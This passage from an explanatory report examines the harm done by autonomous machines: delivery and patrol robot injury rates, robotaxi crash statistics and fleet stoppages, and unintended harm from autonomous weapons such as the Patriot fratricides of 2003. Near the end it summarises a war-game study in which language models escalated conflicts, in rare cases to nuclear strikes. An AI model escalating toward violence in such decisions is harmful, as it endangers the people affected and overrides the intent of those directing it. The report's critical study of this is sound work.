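Calculating an injury rate requires a count of injuries and a measure of use. Knightscope said in 2016 that its K5s had travelled over 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours. According to Gizmodo, the Stanford collision led to the company's first field incident report. Starship claims its robots have travelled 24 million kilometres and made 11 million deliveries in seven countries. The AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page lists five incidents, two of which, in Arizona and Tallinn, involved injuries to people.

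| | K5 patrol robots, to July 2016 | Starship robots, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 40,000 km | 24 million km |
| Reported events with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| Distance per event | 40,000 km | 12 million km |
| People reported hurt | 1 | up to 10 |

Comparing the two robots' injury rates per kilometre is unsound because the K5 moves slowly among shoppers and so spends far longer near people for each kilometre it covers. Its estimated rate is 300 times that of Starship's robots per kilometre. If Starship's robots average 5 km/h, they have run for 4.8 million hours, and the difference per hour is about 70 times. The K5 estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only one injury, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one injury per 7,000 km to one per 1.6 million km. If the guard's story about a second child is true, the estimate doubles.

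The K5's maker reported the scrape and bruise itself, but the Starship count comes from press reports, so two events is a minimum and the true number may be far higher. When the Tallinn crash happened, Estonia's official accident register listed no injuries from delivery robots. The head of road safety at the country's Transport Administration said such accidents may have happened without anyone reporting them to the police.

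People who try to report a minor collision with a robot may not find an agency that takes the report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) describes a woman who called around after a robot hit her from behind and found that nobody seemed to know which agency, if any, records such complaints. Chicago has a reporting system, and CBS News says permits there require companies to report injuries. Companies and victims can still disagree about what happened. The Chicago Tribune (2026) reported that a man who tripped over a robot from the company Serve said he had needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve said he had walked away without visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

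A Chicago petition to pause delivery robots had gathered over 350 incident reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Residents submitted the reports themselves through the campaign's website. The reports may include near misses, blocked pavements and repeat accounts of the same event, so they should not be read as 350 injuries. They do suggest that a database built from news stories misses most incidents.

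The databases also contain errors. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in an incident monitor, lists a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone in its summary, but according to the explanation below it, the article describes no realised harm. The injuries match Shannon's so closely that the summary may have wrongly placed his New Jersey accident in California. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 813* dates the Arizona accident to 19 September 2024, when the police report became public, but the accident happened a year earlier. Anyone counting accidents per year from these dates would get the wrong trend.

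News stories can exaggerate as they pass from one outlet to the next. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) changed TLT's "up to nine" injured to "at least nine". Wilkins also writes that the Arizona robot allegedly rammed Perez repeatedly as she tried to get up, but the police report quoted by 404 Media describes it heading towards her a second time. The amount of coverage doesn't match the severity of the harm either. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports on the Stanford collision, including one from The Mercury News, but only two on the accident that may have broken a woman's spine.

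Starship plans to expand its fleet of delivery robots from 2,700 to 12,000 by 2027, according to Enterprise Estonia's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. If each robot drove as far as it does now and were no safer, injuries would rise more than fourfold.

### What keeps the harm small

Low speed is the main safeguard. Knightscope said the K5 typically moves at 1 mph, which gives it a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at its maximum of 3 mph. Serve and another delivery company, Coco, told CBS News that their robots can't exceed 5 mph and slow down near pedestrians. Paez-Granados and Billard found no significant risk of serious injury to a child from the blow itself at 1.5 metres per second. The 5 mph cap is higher, at 2.2 metres per second, so slowing down near pedestrians matters as much as the cap.

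Low speed can be dangerous on a road because the robot spends longer in the path of traffic. A robot moving at 6 km/h needs six seconds to cross ten metres of road, and at half that speed it needs twelve, so a bus may arrive before it gets across. Stopping can also be dangerous, depending on the place. A robot that halts when something goes wrong in a shopping centre is usually harmless, but another Starship robot got stranded at a railway crossing in Oregon, where a freight train ran over it, according to the AI Incident Database. The accident apparently did no harm beyond the loss of the robot.

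Bumpers and contact sensors help only once a robot has touched somebody. Sensors that work at a distance can prevent the collision, and designers often fit several kinds in case one fails. In March 2026, a Serve robot smashed a glass bus shelter in Chicago. The company said all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the glass, according to the AI Incident Database's *Sidewalk users* page. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* reports that nobody was hurt and that a Coco robot broke another shelter two days later.

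ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the international safety standard that comes closest to covering these machines. It requires makers to identify hazards and reduce the risks in a fixed order, first by designing the hazard out (for example, by making the robot lighter or rounding its edges), then by adding protective functions such as speed limits and automatic stops, and last by warning users. The 2014 edition was written for personal care robots, such as household servants, walking aids and machines that carry people, so it is a poor fit for a patrol robot in a shopping centre. ISO has been working on a revision for service robots in general. Even a robot that meets such a standard can cause an accident like the one in Tallinn if its maker considers only what the robot might hit.

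Several of these safeguards weaken when a robot has legs. A K5 stays where it is when it loses power, but a humanoid may fall on somebody, so an emergency stop could cause an accident. If a 70 kg humanoid's centre of gravity drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than three times the energy of the current K5 at top speed. Limiting a humanoid's walking speed also doesn't limit how fast it can swing an arm or a leg.

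DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz* describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that began to thrash at a public demonstration. The organisers blamed a safety tether attached near its head, which they said disturbed a balance program designed for a robot that can move freely. They also said that the situation had always been under control and that the robot was not fully autonomous. If their explanation is right, a device meant to protect people from a fall caused the violent movements. ISO has begun separate work on robots that must actively keep their balance, but it is limited to industrial robots, which do not include a humanoid greeting visitors at a shop.

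### Harm from a robot that works properly

Robots can harm people they never touch. One that blocks a narrow pavement may force a wheelchair user into the road, and the Chicago petition asked the city to publish its findings on access for disabled people. Patrol robots also watch people. According to Crowe, Stanford Shopping Center used the K5, which carries a video camera, thermal sensors and a microphone, to raise the alarm about unusual noises and "known criminals". A wrong match could lead a guard to confront an innocent shopper, and even accurate recordings can reveal where people went and whom they met. This harm grows with the number of cameras, how long the operator keeps the recordings and how many people can search them, but doesn't depend on the robot's weight or speed. Under the ISO/IEC definition, however, filming people is not in itself harm.

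## What harm do self-driving cars do, singly and as a fleet?

Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) classes the cars of Waymo, the largest American operator, as Level 4, which means the software drives without supervision, but only under certain conditions. The Level 2 systems on sale to the public need an alert driver at all times. A robotaxi can hurt somebody by hitting them, and a fleet can also cause trouble by stopping all at once.

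### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph and had ample room to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

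The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. The car therefore began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her, at 39 mph. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, an average pedestrian hit at that speed has about a 30 per cent risk of death. By a rough calculation, braking hard throughout the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, where the risk is about 1 per cent.

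A safety operator was at the wheel and could have braked much earlier, but she was looking at her phone, so her supervision did not shorten the correction time. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

Early braking can greatly reduce the harm a crash does. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a newer NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child.

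The second well-known case concerns what the car did after the impact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after such crashes. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. That speed would seldom kill a pedestrian who could fall clear, but it was very dangerous for her because she was trapped under the car.

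Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, later imposed a consent order because the company had not fully reported the crash. Teoh and colleagues write that the Tempe and San Francisco crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes, though the crashes may not represent driverless cars in general.

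### How often do driverless cars crash?

Self-driving cars are hard to compare fairly with human drivers because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To address this, Teoh and colleagues read each federal crash report from July 2021 to December 2024. After they removed duplicates, manual driving, incidents off public roads and events that weren't really crashes, 736 remained. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

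Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles by then. The human benchmark covered about 222 billion miles of driving in the same urban areas and years. It excluded motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
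| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 24% (3–169%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

The overall result is fairly secure, since even the top of the interval is far below the human rate. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are not secure, because one crash more or less would change them greatly. The severity of seven of Waymo's crashes was unknown, but even if all seven injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72 per cent below the human rate.

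Waymo's own comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas by June 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or a death. The larger mileage makes the figures for pedestrians and cyclists much more reliable. Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians, where it would expect 93 from human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, where it would expect 65. The figure for serious crashes is still uncertain because there were so few. Waymo equates the 95 per cent reduction to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about three happened where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the 58 as exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

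The IIHS, an institute funded by car insurers, paid for the first study, which was still a preprint in July 2026. Waymo paid for the second, though its staff have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Both studies rely on Waymo's own count of the miles its cars drove.

The choice of human benchmark matters a great deal. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo calculates 6.71. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both choices are defensible. But Waymo's own injury rate across all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, is 55 per cent below even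 the lower IIHS benchmark of 1.49, although Waymo's count includes injuries that were only alleged.

Another criticism is that many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people can be injured when they crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Waymo answers that airbags go off even in empty cars, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have also fallen by 82 per cent. This is a good reply, though it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries is due to empty cars.

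The conditions also differ. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes, so slower streets may account for some of the difference in injuries. None of the cities gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures how people actually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

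These results apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Cruise had 38 police-reportable driverless crashes in 2023 and Waymo had 16, but without Cruise's mileage we can't tell which cars were safer.

### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for early 2026, which would mean about 2.7 deaths over the same distance.

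At the national death rate, about 272 million miles of driving would produce three deaths on average, but by chance there would be none about 5 per cent of the time. A fleet would therefore have to drive about that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was below the national one. Waymo has just reached that distance, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by a passenger car that then fled. With two deaths, the distance required rises to about 570 million miles. Waymo now drives four million miles a week, so it would reach that distance in about a year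 and a half if nobody else died.

Neither death seems to have been the Waymo's fault, but the human statistics also include blameless drivers, so we can't leave these deaths out. The national rate also spreads a death in a collision between two human drivers over the miles of both cars, while a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver counts entirely against Waymo's miles. Counting vehicles involved in fatal crashes is fairer. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 of these in 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect six over the distance Waymo has driven.

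If Waymo's total is two, a result that low would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. This suggests that its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is much weaker if the benchmark is too high. If people on the slower streets that Waymo favours have only half as many fatal crashes as the benchmark, the expected number is three, and two or fewer would occur by chance 42 per cent of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and does not report them separately.

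### When the whole fleet stops

At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, people in the Chinese city of Wuhan began reporting that robotaxis had stopped in traffic. Police counted more than 100 stopped cars, all run by the technology company Baidu, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Citing preliminary evidence, the police blamed a "system malfunction", which they did not explain further. They reported no injuries.

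A system fault stopped Baidu's driverless cars in traffic in Wuhan. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed an SOS button, was told that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to open the door because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some of them called the police, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Singh puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds, so the fault may have stopped a tenth of the fleet or a much larger share.

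A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out the traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived together that replies came late, leaving cars waiting at junctions. The cars waited because they shared a pool of remote workers that was only large enough for an ordinary day, not because they were broken. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

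On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in a traffic jam caused by crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some ran out of battery and stopped in the road, which made the jam worse. Waymo's employees and the local authorities, particularly the fire department, took several hours to clear them. Trock adds that two cars caught fire after driving over fireworks. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* mentions only one fire and says that nobody reported an injury.

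| Stoppage | Cause | Cars | Duration | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut, then too many requests for remote help | Many | Service suspended until the next day | None known |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Unexplained system malfunction | More than 100 | Not published | None |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Traffic jam and empty batteries | Dozens | Several hours | None |

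The effect on emergency services is harder to measure. In July, firefighters spent part of a busy holiday night moving robotaxis. It remains unclear how much the stalled cars delayed fire engines or ambulances during the power cut. The problem predates these stoppages. By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way.

### Recalling a fleet by software

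One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can repair every copy. On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo, the software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions.

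Waymo began installing new software nine days later and finished on 12 January 2024. In February it filed a formal recall covering 444 cars, all of which already had the correction. It therefore took Waymo about a month to correct the whole fleet. Little happened in that month because badly towed pickups are rare.

A company can act faster by taking its cars off the roads where the flaw matters. In May 2026, according to the Arizona Daily Star, Waymo suspended its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars handled construction sites. Federal data showed no incidents of this kind in Phoenix. Trock's article connects the problem to a recall of almost 3,900 cars, nearly nine times as many as in the earlier case. One update can still reach all of them, but an unnoticed flaw now has nearly nine times as many chances to be triggered each day.

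Recalls work less well against a failure like the one in Wuhan, because the cars had already stopped before anyone knew of the fault. Fixing it could only prevent future stoppages.

### The limits of stopping

When a self-driving car can't work out what to do, it usually stops. For a single car on a quiet street this is sensible, because a stationary car has no kinetic energy and other drivers can steer around it. On a fast road, another car may hit it from behind. A driver doing 80 km/h who takes a second and a half to react needs nearly 70 metres to stop, and may not realise in time that the car ahead is stationary.

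Judging by Waymo's figures, being hit from behind seems to be the hardest crash for its cars to avoid. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes, and they are only 48 per cent below the human benchmark, compared with 96 per cent for collisions at junctions. In the IIHS study, another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, while a Waymo ran into the back of another vehicle twice. The driver behind is usually at fault, but a cautious car that brakes where people don't expect it may contribute to some of these crashes.

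When a hundred cars stop together, most have to wait for help, like the 500 patrol robots in the earlier example. Five recovery crews that each need half an hour to reach and move a car would take ten hours to clear them all, even if the stranded cars didn't slow the crews. Two cars that stop side by side may close a street, and the queue behind them can block the next junction.

A power cut or a large crowd may stop many self-driving cars just when ambulances and fire engines are most needed, which can make the harm worse.

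The Cruise car dragged the woman while trying to pull over to the kerb, a manoeuvre meant to keep the road clear. A car should move only if its software can confirm that nobody is underneath it or in its way, which it may be unable to do just after a failure. The safest fallback therefore depends on what has gone wrong. After a collision with a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is until somebody has checked under and around it. If it has only lost its network connection on a ring road, it would do better to continue to the next exit, provided its sensors and brakes still work. Operators can also prevent some mass stoppages, for instance by installing each update on a few cars first or by sending cars to charge before a fireworks display.

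None of the three stoppages has a reported injury, whereas the claimed benefit of ordinary driving is large. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented 841 injury-causing crashes. At their present mileage, they prevent one crash with a serious injury or a death every eight days, or about 46 a year, according to a Waymo statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). If that is right, stoppages would have to cause about 46 such crashes a year to cancel the benefit. The recorded harm from stoppages is far too small to cancel even half that benefit.

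The estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus, and the cars drive empty between trips. But because their injury rate is 82 per cent lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose, if all the miles were equally risky. Crash statistics also miss some of the harm a stoppage can do, which is a more serious gap. Waymo's figures include collisions with its stopped cars, but they would not include the death of a patient who died because stalled taxis held up the ambulance.

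## What harm can autonomous weapons do that their users did not intend?

Weapons are meant to cause harm, so only harm that the user did not intend counts as a failure. Scharre reports that the Department of Defense calls such harm an "unintended engagement". The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

The most obvious failure is an attack on the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft or a school bus. A weapon can also attack at the wrong time. Even if a drone correctly identifies an enemy radar, destroying it during a tense stand-off may start a war that nobody had decided to fight. Or a weapon can use too much force, for instance by killing one sniper with a bomb that brings down a block of flats.

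Weapons also carry far more energy than their motion gives them. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, about 23 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 mph. Only a small part of this energy reaches any one person, but the blast and fragments can hit everybody in a room.

Holding fire is usually the safest fallback for a weapon, as stopping is for a car on a quiet street, but it is a poor one for air defence. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. A system that held fire in every uncertain case might have let one through.

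### A person as a natural stop

Scharre's main argument is that an autonomous weapon can keep repeating a mistake. If a person has to approve each shot, someone who sees the weapon hit the wrong thing can refuse to approve the next one. An autonomous weapon doesn't wait for approval, so in the worst case it goes on attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. Its damage potential is therefore higher than that of a weapon that needs approval, even if it makes mistakes less often.

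Scharre compares weapons that attack radars and could all use the same sensor and software. The HARM is a missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. The Harpy is a small aircraft that circles over a wide area and dives into any radar it finds. Scharre also imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and hunts radars.

| Weapon | What it attacks | Time in the air | Most wrong targets per launch |
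|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | A radar its user has in mind | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy | Any radar it finds in a wide area | Over 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Any radar it finds, possibly over thousands of miles | 8–24 hours | One for each missile it carries |

Like the HARM missile, the Harpy drone can destroy only one target, but it has over 30 times as long in which it could pick a wrong one. Its user can stop launching more Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. If each drone had to radio a picture of its target to a person and wait for permission, it could search just as long, but a software fault would probably lead the drones to destroy one wrong target instead of several.

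Human control makes a bigger difference when many weapons share the same flaw. Suppose 50 drones with four missiles each all mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. If each drone has its own controller, who approves one wrong strike and then notices the error, the drones make 50 wrong attacks. If nobody can intervene, they may make 200. Scharre calls this mass fratricide, using the military word for killing one's own side. He thinks human error is less likely to spread like this, because thousands of soldiers will hardly ever make the same mistake in the same way.

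People can also prevent a first mistake if they have a clear view and a few seconds to act. In April 1999 an American F-15E crew launched a bomb at a suspected Serbian radar, using coordinates from their headquarters. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The coordinates the crew had been given were wrong, and a weapon that simply flew to them would have hit the church.

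### From a ship's gun to a drone over a town

Autonomous weapons are not new. Navies have long used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun mounted on ships, for defence (Heller, 2023). It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of about 1,550, so continuous fire empties the magazine in about 20 seconds. It shoots at fast objects approaching the ship, its bullets reach only a few kilometres, and there are seldom many civilians nearby. It can still kill the wrong person, as it did during an exercise in 1989, when the Phalanx on the USS El Paso fired at the falling remains of a target drone and its rounds killed an officer on another American ship.

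Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College, examines the use of autonomous weapons to attack critical targets, protect forces and deny terrain to an enemy. The mission largely determines how exposed people are to unintended harm. A protective gun fires only at what comes towards it, and a crew can switch it off when no attack is likely. A weapon that denies terrain can attack whoever enters, perhaps long after the soldiers who placed it have left. One that hunts for critical targets can endanger people along its route, and its user may not know which streets it will cross.

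The risk to civilians depends as much on the type of target as on the area. Scharre considers weapons that attack people more hazardous to civilians than those that attack only tanks or radars. A weapon can recognize a radar by its signal, but a man with a rifle may be a fighter or a farmer guarding his house, and even a soldier standing next to him may not be able to tell which. A drone that hunts people over a town therefore has the hardest recognition task and puts the most civilians at risk.

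Its payload may be small, however. Scharre contrasts a quadcopter armed with a pistol with a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs. But a swarm of small weapons can be as dangerous as one large weapon. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 single-use drones and one bomber with 20 large bombs each pick the wrong target in one attack out of 50. On average, the drones make 20 wrong attacks and the bomber 0.4. If a drone kills one person and a bomb kills 30, the average is 20 deaths for the drones and 12 for the bomber. If a shared flaw makes every attack hit the wrong target, the totals are 1,000 and 600.

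### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The best-documented deaths involve the Patriot, an American air defence system whose software tracks objects by radar and classifies them by rules people wrote. It shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. A Patriot crew's screen wrongly showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the automatic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

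The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors. One was that the software defined anti-radiation missiles broadly enough to cover models from all over the world, so a Tornado coming in to land fitted the definition. The board thought the definition should have been narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also blamed the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

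Other factors had little to do with automation. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers could talk to headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The board's statement that the battery was operating "autonomously" refers to this isolation; people launched the missile. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

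On 2 April a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Published accounts conflict. According to Scharre, the system displayed a false ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An operator switched the battery from standby to ready without realising that it was set to fire automatically, and the missile it launched hit the F/A-18 for reasons investigators never settled. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, writes that the system mistook the aircraft itself for a ballistic missile and that the operator approved the attack despite having information that it was not one. The operator therefore had a much larger part in the decision to fire in Lewis's account than in Scharre's. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

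Automation contributed heavily on either account, because the software raised the false alarm and the army had taught its crews to trust the software. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests had shown years earlier that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the warnings never reached operator training. Crews practised routine drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of their skill at tracking other aircraft. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the army had trained them to do.

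The large number of friendly aircraft made mistakes more likely. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the campaign, about 4,500 for each Iraqi missile that the Patriots engaged. If the software mistook one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, false alarms would be as common as real attacks. American Patriots shot down friendly aircraft on only about one sortie in 20,000, but Hawley counts just 11 American engagements in all, so two of the 11 targets they fired at, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

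The Patriot's record supports only part of Scharre's argument. Requiring human approval did not stop a Patriot from shooting down the Tornado. Scharre replies that people did at least halt the system afterwards, while a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept making the same mistake. That seems likely, because the day after the Tornado was shot down, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. But the halt did not prevent the third death ten days later. The crews' training also weakens his claim that people make different mistakes, because soldiers who have all learned to trust the same software may well repeat its error.

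A better arrangement gives the person and the machine different checks to make. Scharre describes C-RAM, which protects American bases against rockets and mortars. The software blocks fire in a zone around each friendly aircraft, and an operator separately confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Either can prevent a bad shot, though the operator needs time to look.

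### Could machines start or widen a war?

Autonomous weapons might also cause far more harm than their own firepower could, by provoking a response. For example, two hostile countries might have armed drones patrolling the same stretch of sea. If one drone mistakes a turn for an attack and fires, the other side's drones could fire back within a second, and nearby ships could launch their own weapons in self-defence. This could happen even if every machine except the first follows its instructions correctly. By the time either commander understands what has happened, both countries could have lost people, and each could believe the other started it.

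Scharre compares this mainly to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Trading programs reacting to one another seem to have made the fall worse, though researchers dispute what started it. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices drop too fast. Nobody can impose a similar pause on two armies, so each would have to build its own way to halt its weapons.

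He also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American nuclear missiles on 26 September 1983. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The case is a good argument for keeping people in charge of nuclear decisions, but it is less relevant to fast machines, because Petrov had minutes to think.

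The rest of the evidence for the escalation argument comes mostly from war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a game set in a future crisis in East Asia, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can show that this is possible, but not how often it would happen.

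*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human players with language models, the programs behind chatbots. Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country. Each simulated day, every country sent messages and chose from actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

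These results are a reason not to let such models choose a country's strategy. We can't infer much from them about drones that react in milliseconds, because every country moved once a day and the models controlled no weapons directly. There was also no comparison group of people, so we can't tell whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Drones may also make escalation less likely, because a government has less to avenge when it loses a drone than when it loses a pilot.

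### The case that the danger is overstated

Lewis's study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that the practical risk behind the most common worries about AI in war was low. These worries are that AI will destroy humanity, that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, that nobody would be accountable for them and that they can't tell soldiers from civilians. He thought that people with these worries either assume a general, human-like AI or ignore the planning, rules and training that surround every use of force.

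Lewis also describes "serious and immediate risks" from military AI, including attacks on civilians and on one's own side, so people who cite his verdict as proof of safety misread it. He worries about biased training data, lost communications, operators who trust a system too much and tests designed for machines that never change. These concerns are close to Scharre's. Lewis's view that human-like AI lay far in the future is eight years old and is now a poor basis for policy, though the weapons known to be in use still do narrow jobs.

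Lewis argues that whether software can tell soldiers from civilians depends on the setting. Software can easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but not an insurgent without a uniform from a local man with a gun. An army could therefore use the same software lawfully against missiles and unlawfully in a village. He suggests an ethical standard from the philosophers Simpson and Müller, under which a machine must put civilians at less risk than a human soldier would.

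Soldiers often kill civilians because they misidentify them, and Lewis thinks software could reduce such errors or warn that people have entered the target area after the strike was planned. A machine also doesn't shoot out of fear or revenge. Deptula goes further than Lewis in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* and argues that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve the ethical use of force when experienced operators use them.

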